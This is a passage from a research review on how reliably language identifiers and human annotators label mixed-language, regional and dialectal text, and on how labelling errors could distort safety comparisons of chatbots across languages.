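| GlotLID | 96 | 96.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 68.0 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 80.4 | 66.4 | 61.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 86.2 | 65.5 | 57.8 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 67.9 | 98.0 (one language) | 43.5 |

GlotLID's score falls by 28 points between clean translations and web text. But the CommonLID averages make identifiers look worse than they are on most lines. Four of the 109 languages have only one line each, and if an identifier mislabels a few lines from other languages as one of these, that language's F1 score can fall close to zero. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also reports accuracy over 58 of the languages, where GlotLID labelled 94.6% of lines correctly but had an average F1 of 83.5. The low scores are mostly in the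 smaller languages, which are often the subject of safety comparisons.

The method Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used to find the lines probably has the opposite effect. They selected candidate pages for each language using three existing identifiers and an older collection, because volunteers could not search the whole web for a language such as Ligurian. Text that no program recognised therefore had little chance of entering the test.

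Many of the errors involve names, lists and references. GlotLID labelled the line "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Chinese reference as Hebrew. In their announcement of the data set, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also describe a program that labelled a list of French hotel-review headings as Maltese and a French blog title in alternating capitals as not language. In at least one published example, the human label seems to be wrong. The volunteer labelled the line Uzbek and GlotLID labelled it Uyghur, but it is about religious freedom for Uyghurs and has Uyghur word endings. Only 12.9% of the lines had more than one annotator. Of those, 3.2% had conflicting labels, and more than half of the conflicts were between two kinds of Arabic.

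In *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, van der Goot (2025) retrained five kinds of identifier on the same data to find out which properties of a text matter most. Adding languages, scripts or language families made little difference. The hardest condition was a change of domain, such as training on religious writing and then labelling news. The identifiers usually did as well on 100 characters as on 1,000, but even the most robust one performed poorly on 10. Chat messages are often short, and they are a new domain for an identifier trained on Wikipedia and Bible translations.

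Better identifier designs have so far raised scores by less than these differences between domains. *What Language is This?* (2026) introduces an identifier built on a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for a language model. On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, its average F1 was 94.9, against 93.3 for fastText.

Good scores on held-out text can mislead. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained identifiers that covered up to 1,629 languages and did well on held-out text, then used them to collect web pages. For many of the smaller languages, human judges found that only about 5% of the collected text was in the right language. The causes included the rarity of these languages (as in the constructed Swahili log), the change of domain and the resemblance between languages. Filtering with word lists and using a more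 powerful kind of model raised the median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%.

Twitter's English label had a precision of 99% or 70%, depending on the sample. For their 2015 report, the company's engineers accepted a label without human review whenever three identifiers agreed on it, which happened for about two thirds of tweets. In an informal check, fewer than 1% of these labels were wrong. This shortcut would be riskier with today's identifiers, because many share one design, and programs with the same design and similar training data can agree on a wrong label. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) calls fastText classifiers the de facto standard for large collections.

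### Recognising two languages in one text

Ojo and colleagues also tested the programs on sentences mixing two languages, using ten language pairs, most of them English with another language. They took the two highest-scoring languages from each program and counted a full match when both were right. The highest full-match rate was 16%, by OpenLID on Basque-Spanish. On 7,440 Hindi-English sentences, no program got above 0.5%. The programs often identified one of the two languages but rarely both.

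*MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) shows with an example why a language identifier's second-ranked language is a poor guide to the second language in a mixed sentence. A Turkish sentence ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranks Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Albanian, and ranks English fifteenth. The Turkish words raise the scores of every language that resembles Turkish, and the English words are too few to offset this.

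Burchell and colleagues tried to solve this with MultiLID, a program that scores each language independently, so Turkish and English can both score close to one. It always returns the highest-scoring language, and adds the second-highest if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average. It identified exactly the right pair in 6% of mixed Turkish-English sentences, compared with 1% for OpenLID with a cut-off. Its best result on mixed text was 15%, on Indonesian-English, and it scored 2% on Spanish-English. On clean single-language text, it gave exactly the right label 86% of the time.

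OpenLID missed English much more often than it missed Turkish or Indonesian. In the Turkish-English set, where nearly every sentence contains both languages, it detected Turkish in 95% of the sentences that contained it and English in 3%. In the Indonesian-English set, it detected Indonesian in 73% and English in 7%. It returned no label for 12% of the mixed Spanish-English sentences, compared with 0.1% of clean text. Spelling caused some of the stranger results. OpenLID labelled one Turkish-English message with drawn-out words such as "bursaaaaa" as Latvian, and MultiLID labelled it as Latgalian and Wolof.

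### Masking the dominant language

MaskLID, the method of Kargaran and colleagues, needs no new training. It works with an existing identifier in rounds:

1. The identifier labels the whole text, for example as Turkish.
2. The method checks each word separately and removes those for which Turkish is among the most likely languages. A word doesn't need to have Turkish in first place, so words that look slightly more Azerbaijani go too.
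3. If enough text remains, the identifier labels what is left, and the process repeats.

In the coffee-shop sentence, the first round removes almost all the Turkish. OpenLID then labels the remainder English with a probability of 0.9999.

With MaskLID added, GlotLID identified exactly the right pair of languages in 91 of 333 Turkish-English sentences, up from 4. The count rose from 5 to 29 of 253 for Hindi-English and from 0 to 22 of 712 for Nepali-English. The combination still assigned only one language to most mixed sentences. It also added false second languages to English-only sentences, reducing the number with exactly the right label from 486 to 459 of 508. Raising the minimum remaining text from 20 to 25 bytes restored the right label for 14 English-only sentences but lost 24 of the correct Turkish-English results.

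Kargaran and colleagues note that this length requirement rules out single inserted words. The laptop sentence from the first section has five English words totalling 29 letters, so enough text would remain for a second round. But the identifier would first have to recognise the romanised Hindi, then remove it without also removing the English.

### Choosing all the word labels at once

Radoła and colleagues found two weaknesses in MaskLID. It relies on unreliable single-word scores from standard language identifiers, and it decides one round at a time, so removing too many words in the first round may leave too few to identify the second language. In one French-Wolof sentence, it mistook the French word "vraiment" for Wolof, removed it, and then failed to detect French.

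For the first problem, they trained a new identifier on isolated words as well as sentences. The mean probability that it gave the correct language for a single word was 0.50, up from 0.31. For the second, they replaced the rounds with an integer linear program, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under fixed rules. Each choice is whether a given word belongs to a given language. In simplified form, the method looks for the choices that maximise

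(1/T) Σ c(l,t) · y(l,t) − P · (number of languages used)

where T is the number of words, c(l,t) is the identifier's score for language l on word t, and y(l,t) is 1 if the word is assigned to that language and 0 otherwise. Each word can have at most one language. The penalty P stops the method from adding a language to explain one or two odd words.

Suppose the penalty is 15 per language, and the best labelling averages 30 per word with Hindi alone and 50 with Hindi and English. After the penalties, Hindi alone scores 15 and the pair scores 20, so the method returns both languages. If the pair averaged only 40, it would score 10, and the method would return Hindi alone.

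The full version also discounts the scores of the second language and sets a minimum length for each language. Radoła and colleagues tested three settings on eight language pairs and on single-language texts. The table shows how often each method returned exactly the right set of languages.

| Method | Mixed texts | Single-language texts |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, top language only | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID, top two languages | 20% | 0% |
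| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| New identifier with MaskLID | 39% | 94% |
| New identifier with integer program, no penalty | 67% | 4% |
| The same, balanced setting | 54% | 88% |
| The same, setting for single-language text | 42% | 96% |

Without a penalty, the method finds two thirds of the mixed pairs because it labels almost everything as mixed. It typically labels English-only text as a mix of English and Dutch, or of English and French.

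The best setting depends on how much of the text is mixed. If the rates in the table hold for a log of 10,000 messages, 1,000 of them mixed, the balanced setting would label 540 of the mixed messages correctly but add a false second language to roughly 1,000 of the others. The setting for single-language text would label 420 mixed messages correctly and add a false second language to roughly 300 others. A researcher who wanted to report mixed prompts as a separate category would need to check by hand how many of the messages labelled as mixed really are.

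These percentages also depend on the test texts. GlotLID's top two languages were both right for 20% of the mixed texts in the test by Radoła and colleagues, but for only about 3% on average across the ten language pairs in the test by Ojo and colleagues. One likely reason is that Radoła and colleagues removed emojis, links and texts shorter than 20 characters. They also used a program to convert their Hindi-only test sentences from Devanagari to Latin script, which gives more regular spellings than people use when they type.

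The method is slow. On its balanced setting, it took 25 seconds to process 80 sentences of about 80 characters each on a desktop computer. At that rate, a million messages of that length would take more than three days.

### Labelling every word in context

A word-level tagger gives each word its own language label. Researchers can then calculate the share of each language in a text and label the text by whichever rule they choose. Earlier taggers mostly handled one known pair of languages. Names, words shared by several languages and words that combine two languages make the task harder as the list of languages grows.

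Language identification is much easier when the languages are known in advance. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), a study of language models that switch languages while reasoning, labelled words with Lingua, an identifier designed for short texts, and used other tools for languages that Lingua does not support. The study separated Amharic and Burmese words from English ones by script. Average accuracy was 93% on its own validation set.

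MixLID, from Hong and colleagues, handles 111 combinations of language and script and does not need the expected ones specified in advance. It starts from a pretrained language model that processes each word together with its neighbours, unlike fastText, which ignores word order. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 123 million single-language sentences, giving every ordinary word the label of its sentence. They then trained it on about 634,000 mixed texts. Some were existing mixed sentences, and they made others by swapping English words with the loanwords that other languages had taken from them.

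On eleven language pairs from the ACS collection, MixLID labelled 93% of words correctly, compared with 72% for the next-best program and 34% for MaskLID, which is not mainly a word tagger. MixLID's accuracy was 54% after the first stage of training, so most of the improvement came from the second stage, which used mixed text. That text also came from ACS, which probably made this test easier. Three language pairs from CodeMixBench provide a fairer test, and on these MixLID's accuracy rose from 77% after the first stage to 94.5% after both.

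This is a much better result than the sentence-level methods suggest, but the two kinds of score are not comparable, because a text can have most of its words labelled correctly and still be given the wrong set of languages. None of the pairs included Hindi or another Indian language, so the results do not show how well MixLID would handle Hinglish in Latin letters.

### Language models as identifiers

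Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model which language a text is in. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tried this with four OpenAI models on 15,000 texts from their combined test sets. The best model, GPT-5, had an average F1 of 91.8 on 76 widely covered languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. The gap was wider on African languages (66.6 for GPT-5 against 90.6 for GlotLID) and across 1,351 languages (70.3 against 90.0).

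The comparison favours GlotLID in the smaller languages, because many of the test texts and most of GlotLID's training texts in those languages are from the Bible. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5 scored about 9 points above GPT-4o on African languages.

Yang and Chai asked language models to label individual words in mixed text. Their prompt listed the possible labels and included one worked example, which is more help than a model would have with an unsorted log. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version trained to follow single instructions instead of holding conversations. One model's score may therefore be a poor guide to the performance of even a closely related model.

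Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, labelled the languages in real chatbot messages from students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, spelled Papiamentu on one island and Papiamento on the other. They rejected langid.py because it does not cover the creole. GlotLID covers it but gives each message only one label, so they instead had GPT-5.4-mini name each message's dominant language and list any others, then reviewed and corrected the labels by hand. They had hoped to tell the spellings apart, but many messages were too short, so they merged the two spellings into one label.

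### Chatbot prompts and safety results

The students' messages averaged 6 to 11 words, depending on the chatbot and the topic. The lines in CommonLID average 215 characters, several times as long. The main tests of identifiers use translations, stories, tweets, web pages and transcribed speech, but none uses chatbot prompts. Prompts can also contain things that these texts mostly lack, such as pasted computer code or an English document with a question about it in Hindi.

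The students rarely mixed languages within a message but often changed language from one message to the next. For users like these, giving each message one label could work well, while giving the whole conversation one label would hide the changes. Text from Hinglish speakers who mix languages within a sentence would need one of the methods for mixed text.

The lopsided errors matter for safety comparisons because they act as an unintended rule for labelling mixed prompts. OpenLID would put nearly all mixed Turkish-English prompts in the Turkish group. If a model handled mixed prompts less safely than plain ones, it would then look less safe in Turkish than it is. The identifier in the study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, labelled many mixed Hindi-English prompts English. A researcher who runs one identifier on a multilingual log may therefore be applying a different rule to mixed text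 in each language.

None of these tests recorded how a chatbot responded to the texts, so they cannot show whether identifiers make more errors on prompts that the chatbot refuses or answers unsafely. To measure how identification errors affect a safety comparison between languages, researchers would need real prompts with human language labels and a safety judgement on each response. They could then calculate the gap between languages using the human labels and again using the identifier's labels.

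## Annotation studies of mixed text

Tests of language identifiers use human labels as the correct answers. But annotators labelling mixed-language text need a rule for what counts as mixing, and a different rule can change the labels of thousands of texts.

### Russian loanwords in Kazakh

Most people in Kazakhstan speak both Kazakh and Russian, and many use both in one message. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, collected such messages from Telegram and customer reviews. Both languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, but each has some letters of its own. Savelyev first labelled a message as mixed if it contained both Kazakh-only and Russian-only letters. This rule selected 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages, but Savelyev read them and accepted only 460, or 1.7% of them, as mixed. Everyday Kazakh has many Russian loanwords, so plain Kazakh messages often contained both kinds of letter.

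Savelyev then wrote a stricter rule. A message with an established Russian loanword still counts as Kazakh, and only messages that switch language between clauses count as mixed. "Качествосы жақсы, арзан" ("The quality is good, it's cheap") is Kazakh because the Russian word for quality has a Kazakh ending and the grammar is Kazakh. "Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді" ("Great courier, brought it on time") is mixed because a Kazakh clause follows a Russian one.

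Savelyev labelled 3,076 messages: 1,000 as Russian, 999 as Kazakh and 1,077 as mixed. The table shows how several programs performed on 461 of these messages, of which 161 were mixed.

| Program | Precision for "mixed" | Recall for "mixed" | Messages labelled mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, second version | 66% | 49% | 120 |
| HeLI, which uses word lists | 59% | 53% | 146 |
| HeLI on runs of two or three words | 93% | 69% | 120 |
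| Classifier using three-character sequences | 94% | 71% | 121 |
| Lingua, second version | 77% | 99% | 207 |
| XLM-R, a language model tuned on Savelyev's labels | 95% | 95% | 161 |

Lingua over-labelled the most. About 48 of the 207 messages it labelled "mixed" were in one language. FastText and the basic version of HeLI also labelled single-language messages as mixed, but they missed so many real switches that they undercounted mixed text overall.

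Savelyev concludes that the labelling rule matters more than the model. The table cannot show this, because Savelyev scored every program under the same rule, and the choice of program made a large difference. The Telegram messages are better evidence, because all 27,628 count as mixed under the letter rule but only 460 do under the written rule.

One test came close to varying the rule while keeping the same program, HeLI. When Savelyev let HeLI label single words as well as runs of two or three words, recall rose from 69% to 78%, but the number of Kazakh messages wrongly labelled mixed rose from 8 to 14. Deleting a list of shared loanwords before running HeLI did not help.

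The tuned XLM-R model labelled 4.9% of 331,468 messages and reviews as mixed, which is probably too high. In the test, it wrongly labelled 8 of the 300 single-language messages as mixed. At that error rate, the true share in the full collection would be about 2.5%, and about half of the "mixed" labels would be wrong. Eight errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true share could be between almost zero and about 4%.

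Savelyev was the only annotator, so there is no measure of agreement. The labels also seem to treat the two languages differently. At least five messages labelled mixed have just one Kazakh word in a Russian sentence, although under the rule "mixed" applies only to switches between clauses. A Kazakh sentence with one Russian loanword is still labelled Kazakh. In a safety comparison, labels like these would keep lightly mixed text in the Kazakh group but remove it from the Russian group.

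### Names, cognates and transcription errors

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CS-YODAS*, searched YouTube transcripts for code-mixed speech. They used a language model to label each line with its primary language and any others present. They describe the primary language as the "dominant or matrix language", but they instructed the model to list languages "in order of prevalence", which is closer to the dominant-word rule.

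Annotators checked 100 of the lines the model had flagged as mixed for each of seven primary languages, and found that only 18% were. Yan and colleagues list three common kinds of false positive. The first is transcription errors, where stray text looks like English, such as "param" in a Japanese line. The second is proper nouns, such as the Korean word for the English language in a Korean line. The third is cognates, words that look alike in two languages, such as "phase" in a French sentence.

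The annotators answered five questions about each line: whether the transcript was correct, whether the first language was present, whether the second was present, whether the first was the matrix language, and whether all the words in the second were proper nouns. Yan and colleagues then gave the model 100 of these answers for each language as examples and had it answer the same questions for every line. They kept a line only if the first four answers were yes and the last was no.

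This raised precision to 70%, but the filter kept only 84 of the 171 lines that annotators considered mixed. It kept 34 of 42 for Hindi and 2 of 30 for Russian. In many of the Russian and Japanese lines it missed, the only foreign words were names, which annotators had accepted as mixing. Whether names count as mixing can therefore change how much mixed text a language appears to have, and the effect may be much larger in some languages than in others.

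### Problems with counting words

Under the dominant-word rule, a label can depend on a single word. One example is a 17-word message in *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021). The message begins "bus office me hn" and ends "kaam k point of view say you know". In full, it means roughly "Just at the office, Saturday is a bit slow for work, you know."

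A human annotator counted nine Hindi words and eight English ones in the message. The word "say" is a spelling of the Hindi "se" ("from"), and mistaking it for English would change the count to nine to eight for English. The annotator labelled "bus" as English, but it is probably the Hindi "bas" ("just"), which would make the count ten to seven for Hindi. The Kazakh-Russian courier message is tied at two words in each language, or has three Kazakh words and one Russian if "курьер" counts as a loanword.

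Names and technical terms can also affect which language a text is labelled as. Srivastava and Singh treat "Tendulkar scored more centuries than Kohli in Delhi" as entirely English, despite the Indian names. *TurEngMix* (Dogan, Nguyen-Le and Mendelsohn, 2026) gave names their own label in a set of Turkish forum posts. Of the 15,012 words, 1,992 were English and 1,042 were names, many of technology products and companies. If all the names counted as English, the English total would rise by about half, and posts about technology would be more likely to get an English label.

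Turkish also attaches its endings to English words, as in "influencerlarımız" ("our influencers"). Such words, including names with Turkish endings, have no obvious category in a count by language. They made up 2.6% of the total but appeared in 66% of the posts.

The endings also make word counts uneven. "Tweetlememesi" is one word, while its English translation, "the fact that they do not tweet", has seven. Someone who expresses half of a message in each language will therefore tend to use more English words than Turkish, which biases the dominant-word rule towards English. Counting characters instead would reduce this problem but create another for Chinese, where a whole word may be one or two characters.

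English also uses many short function words, such as "the" and "of", which raise its word count but add little content. Counting only content words would remove them but favour whichever language supplies the inserted words. In *CS-YODAS*, most English words inserted into other languages were content words or names. Its proportion of inserted English function words was about half that of an artificially generated collection.

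### Conflicts between word counts and grammar

Iakovenko and Hain give the example "还有chicken noodles" ("and also chicken noodles"), in which most of the words are English but the function word is Mandarin. They compared word counts with their three grammatical tests in conversations from Miami that mix English and Spanish. English made up 66% of the words in the mixed utterances, but depending on the test, it supplied the grammar in only 31% to 45% of the utterances that the test could classify.

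This difference may be partly because one figure counts words and the other counts utterances. To compare labels for the same utterances, Iakovenko and Hain used a correlation score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Word counts scored 0.99 against the test based on lone inserted words, 0.67 against function words and 0.28 against word order. The 0.99 is unsurprising because a language that surrounds single foreign words usually supplies most of the words.

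The word-order test is probably too unreliable to settle the question. On 91 Miami utterances with human labels, its F1 score was 67%, while the function-word test scored 93% on the utterances it could classify. Even so, 0.67 means that word counts and function words often give different labels. The direction of the difference varies. In the Singaporean conversations, 42% of the words were English, but the function-word test found English grammar in 49% of the utterances it could classify.

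Grammar does not always determine the main, or matrix, language of a mixed message. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) explains that matrix language theory applies within a clause, so a message with one clause in each language has no single matrix language. Bullock, Guzmán and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the presence of a Matrix Language in code-switching*, tested whether three common definitions of the term agree on Spanish-English sentences. According to the survey, different definitions agree reliably only when a sentence has simple insertions from another language.

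### Code-mixing indices

Instead of choosing one language, researchers can measure how mixed a text is. The most popular measure is the code-mixing index:

CMI = 100 × (1 − w_max / (n − u))

Here n is the number of words and other items in the text, u is the number that belong to no language, such as names and hashtags, and w_max is the number of words in the most common language. If no item belongs to a language, the index is 0. The office message has nine Hindi words and eight English ones, so its index is 100 × (1 − 9/17), or 47. The maximum for two languages is 50. *Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (2020) counts a document as significantly mixed if its index is 40 or above.

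The index depends on the label of every word. Srivastava and Singh ran five identifiers on the office message, and one labelled every word English, which would lower the message's index from 47 to 0.

Even with perfect word labels, the index does not show which language dominates, because a text that is 80% Hindi gets the same score as one that is 80% English. It also ignores word order, so Srivastava and Singh could shuffle "FATHER ab hospital mein hi rahenge" ("Father will now stay in hospital") into nonsense without changing the score.

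The index also does not measure how often a speaker switches languages. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), a collection of African code-mixed speech, the Swahili and Luganda recordings both have an index of about 26, but the Swahili speakers switched an average of 10.3 times per utterance, more than twice as often as the Luganda speakers.

Some researchers add the number of switch points to the formula to capture switching. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) does this and calls the result the code-mixing index. *Language Diversity* (2025) uses the same name for the share of a text that is English. It estimates that share from a dictionary in Yoruba and Kinyarwanda texts and from Latin letters in Amharic texts. The table shows the values of all three versions for constructed ten-word texts, on a scale where the original index runs from 0 to 0.5.

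| Text | Original index | With switch points | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Five Hindi words, then five English | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hindi and English alternating word by word | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

An index value from one paper therefore cannot serve as a cut-off in another unless both use the same formula.

### How often annotators agree

Studies usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

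κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of labels that agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Correcting for chance matters when one label is very common. In *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025), a language model and fastText gave the same label to 71% of words, but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that the two would have agreed on about 61% of words by chance.

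*COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) is the largest study here. Three annotators labelled 25,772 Hindi-English sentences, with a kappa of 0.976 for the matrix language and 0.834 for the language of each word. People can therefore agree very closely on which language supplies the grammar even when they disagree about some of the words.

These sentences were easier to label than a raw chat log would be, because the team had removed single-language sentences, sentences with a third language and fragments of fewer than five words. For the word labels, the annotators also started from a program's suggestions and changed about 19% of them. Seeing the same suggestions could have made the annotators agree more often. They labelled the matrix language without suggestions.

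Two annotators of *TurEngMix* agreed less on words combining Turkish and English (kappa 0.75) than on words overall (kappa 0.96). They disagreed mainly about loanwords such as "videolar" ("videos"), which could be Turkish or mixed. The 0.75 is uncertain because the annotators compared only 203 words, of which perhaps three were mixed. In *PERCEPT* (2026), a Persian-English collection, annotators deciding which words were code-mixed agreed with an F1 score of 86%.

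Srivastava and Singh asked three bilingual people to rate how mixed ten sentences were, from 0 to 10, and some of the ratings differed widely. One sentence, entirely in romanised Hindi, received 0, 1 and 9, perhaps because the third person treated the Latin letters as a sign of mixing. Another, which included the words "dieting" and "green tea", received 10, 2 and 10.

An "ambiguous" label lets annotators record doubt, but programs rarely learn to use it. In *Multilingual Identification of English Code-Switching*, Sterner (2024) trained separate programs on three collections that have this label. The programs identified none of the 132 ambiguous words in the Hindi-English and Spanish-English tests, and one of 32 in the Nepali-English test. Sterner also found that collections differ in whether they have separate labels for names, shared words and words combining two languages, so scores on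 different collections may not measure performance on the same task.

Test data can contain errors of this kind too. In *Code-Switching and Syntax*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) checked 100 German-English examples from the ACS collection and found that 84 were genuinely mixed. A program labelled the words in ACS, so MixLID's high score there may partly reflect agreement with that program.

### One label, several labels or a separate group

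Giving each text a single label makes results simple to report and easy to compare with earlier studies. Each text counts once, and the groups stay large. If 4.9% of 1,000 prompts are mixed, a separate mixed group has only 49 prompts, and an unsafe-response rate of 10% in that group has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Splitting the group by matrix language would leave even less data for each estimate. Where mixing is this rare, a single label does little harm unless the model behaves very differently on mixed prompts.

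Burchell and colleagues favour labelling each sentence with the set of languages it contains. Annotators then do not have to choose a dominant language, and the researchers argue that this is less ambiguous than labelling every word. Some ambiguity remains, because even experts disagree about single-word switches, such as "senior" in "hoy me siento bien senior" ("today I feel very senior"). Burchell and colleagues recommend choosing a definition of mixing that suits the task.

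Allowing a prompt to have more than one language label also makes the language groups overlap. In the earlier constructed test, counting each of the 500 mixed prompts in both languages gives an unsafe-response rate of 20% for both Hindi and English. The gap between the two languages is correctly zero, but both rates are twice the true 10% for plain prompts.

Putting mixed messages in a separate group avoids this. Some programs treat each language pair, such as Hindi-English, as a separate category. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (2026) points out that such a program can recognise only the pairs in its training data. A mixed group can also combine messages that contain one word from another language with messages that change language halfway through, and a model may not handle both equally safely.

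For a safety study, the most useful approach is probably to record the matrix language, the other languages present and whether those appear only in names, much as the *CS-YODAS* annotators did. Researchers could then report a single label where the groups are small, separate the mixed prompts where there are enough, and recalculate the gap under other rules without reannotating the texts.

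## Studies of regional and closely related languages

A language identifier can mistake a regional language for a larger one even when the text contains only one language. Awadhi, from northern India, shares a script and much of its vocabulary with Hindi. If an identifier labels Awadhi prompts as Hindi, the evaluation counts the model's behaviour in Awadhi towards the Hindi rate and produces no separate rate for Awadhi.

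### Missing labels

An identifier mislabels text in any language it has no label for. The second version of OpenLID had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, which is also common. According to *OpenLID-v3*, it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. When people inspected the "Bosnian" part of a large web collection sorted this way, half of it was Serbian.

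Test sets can also be mislabelled. One set of translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has seven texts labelled Occitan, a language of southern France, but four of them are in neighbouring Francoprovençal. OpenLID, which had no label for Francoprovençal, labelled 31% of the "Occitan" samples as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy.

Adding the missing label solves only part of the problem. The third version of OpenLID can label Latin-script Serbian, but it recognised only 54% of 1,060 Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates. Human readers can often tell Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian apart by their spelling. For example, milk is "mleko" in Serbian and "mlijeko" in Bosnian and Croatian. Despite such clues, the program often confused Serbian and Bosnian when a text also contained words the two languages share. Texts with no distinguishing clues accounted for about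 a fifth of the errors examined for a combination of OpenLID and GlotLID.

### Broad codes and their largest members

Some standard language codes cover a group of languages. "Malay", for example, can mean Standard Malay or a group that also includes Indonesian. The first version of OpenLID needed a separate label for each language, but many of its source texts had broad or ambiguous codes. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023), Burchell, Birch and colleagues reassigned these codes to the dominant individual language.

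This gave them more useful data for some languages, such as Eastern Yiddish, which still had only 911 lines of training text. But when they reassigned "Malay" to Standard Malay, performance dropped sharply because the broad code covered very diverse languages. They then took a more conservative approach. They don't report the size of either effect.

Broad codes also make identifiers hard to score. The CommonLID test set has 28,224 lines labelled "Malay", 343 labelled "Standard Malay" and 33,828 labelled "Indonesian", and some lines appear under both "Malay" and "Indonesian". Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that their automatic scoring can fail to match a broad code with a narrow one, so it may mark a correct answer of "Standard Malay" wrong when the line is labelled "Malay".

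### Measured confusion between related languages

Burchell and colleagues tested OpenLID on 1,012 professionally translated sentences in each of 201 languages. The table shows the label recall and precision implied by their published scores.

| Language | Label recall | Label precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 99% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 99% | 81% |
| Awadhi | 52% | 98% |
| Maithili | 98% | nearly 100% |
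| Indonesian | 94% | 92% |
| Standard Malay | 97% | 93% |
| Chinese in traditional characters | 99% | 50% |
| Cantonese | 0.3% | 38% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 59% | 21% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 85% | 28% |

OpenLID missed 490 of the 1,012 Awadhi sentences. The scores don't show which labels these sentences received, but it wrongly labelled 584 sentences as Hindi or Bhojpuri, and many of those were probably Awadhi. The languages can be told apart. An identifier from the translation project NLLB, with the same design but different training data, had an F1 score of 0.96 on Awadhi, compared with 0.68 for OpenLID.

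A safety researcher who selected text using OpenLID's Awadhi label would get almost entirely Awadhi text, but would miss about half of the Awadhi available. The missing half probably looks more like Hindi, and a model trained mostly on Hindi might handle it better. The measured failure rate for Awadhi could therefore be too high.

OpenLID labelled only three of the 1,012 Cantonese sentences as Cantonese and 1,004 as Chinese in traditional characters, a category based on Mandarin. The NLLB identifier labelled 537 of the Cantonese sentences correctly, but it also labelled 502 of the traditional Chinese sentences as Cantonese and only 440 correctly.

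Burchell and colleagues asked four native speakers to look at the texts. The speakers could not confidently tell Cantonese from Mandarin, because the two are very similar in formal writing. Much of OpenLID's Cantonese training text was colloquial, but the test sentences were formal. OpenLID might therefore do better on casual chat than on this test, but a formal prompt from a Cantonese speaker may contain nothing that identifies it as Cantonese.

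The results for Arabic were even worse. OpenLID recognised one of the 1,012 sentences in Ta'izzi-Adeni, a dialect of Yemen, and only about a fifth of the sentences it labelled Modern Standard Arabic had that label in the test set. Leaving out eight Arabic dialects raised OpenLID's average F1 score from 0.927 to 0.959. The third version of OpenLID merges eight dialects into a single Arabic label. This avoids the confusion, but researchers can no longer use the program to compare safety between those dialects.

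### Sentences valid in several varieties

Some of these apparent errors are correct answers that are scored as wrong. In *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, Keleg and Magdy (2023) trained a program to assign tweets to the dialects of 18 countries, and its answers matched the test labels 51% of the time. They then showed native speakers of seven dialects 490 tweets that the program had assigned to their dialect but that had a different label in the test. The speakers judged 325 (66%) to be valid in their dialect. Counting these as correct raised the average F1 score for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72.

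The 66% may be somewhat high, since earlier studies found that annotators attribute too many sentences to their own dialect. But the dialects do overlap, and in one collection of translations, "Where is the station?" has the same translation in the dialects of 12 countries.

Keleg and Magdy also calculate how well a program could do if it had to give each sentence one label. If P_n is the share of sentences valid in exactly n dialects, then

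highest expected accuracy = P_1 + P_2/2 + P_3/3 + …

The formula assumes that each sentence's test label is an arbitrary choice among the dialects in which the sentence is valid, so a program can only guess which one was chosen. If 40% of sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, an ideal program would average only 80% accuracy.

A larger study measured the overlap between Arabic dialects directly. For *NADI 2024* (2024), three native speakers from each country judged whether someone from their country could have written each of 1,120 tweets. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) extended these judgements to 11 countries, took the majority view for each country and grouped the countries into five regions. Of 978 dialect tweets, 56% were valid in more than one region and 12% in all five. The researchers had excluded tweets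 that a program identified as Modern Standard Arabic, so the shared formal language is unlikely to explain much of the overlap.

The formula above gives a maximum expected accuracy of between 58% and 69% for a program that assigns one region to each of these tweets. The exact figure depends on how many of the remaining tweets were valid in two, three or four regions.

Discarding short tweets would not remove the overlap, because many tweets of 16 to 25 words were valid in several countries. The number of countries in which a tweet was valid correlated less strongly with its length (−0.28) than with how far it departed from Modern Standard Arabic (−0.52).

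Lists of typical dialect words are also unreliable. Of 60 tweets containing a word from one published Egyptian list, speakers accepted 36 as Egyptian and only 21 as exclusively Egyptian. One listed word means "someone" in Egyptian Arabic but "limit" in Modern Standard Arabic, so it also appears in tweets from Algeria and Tunisia.

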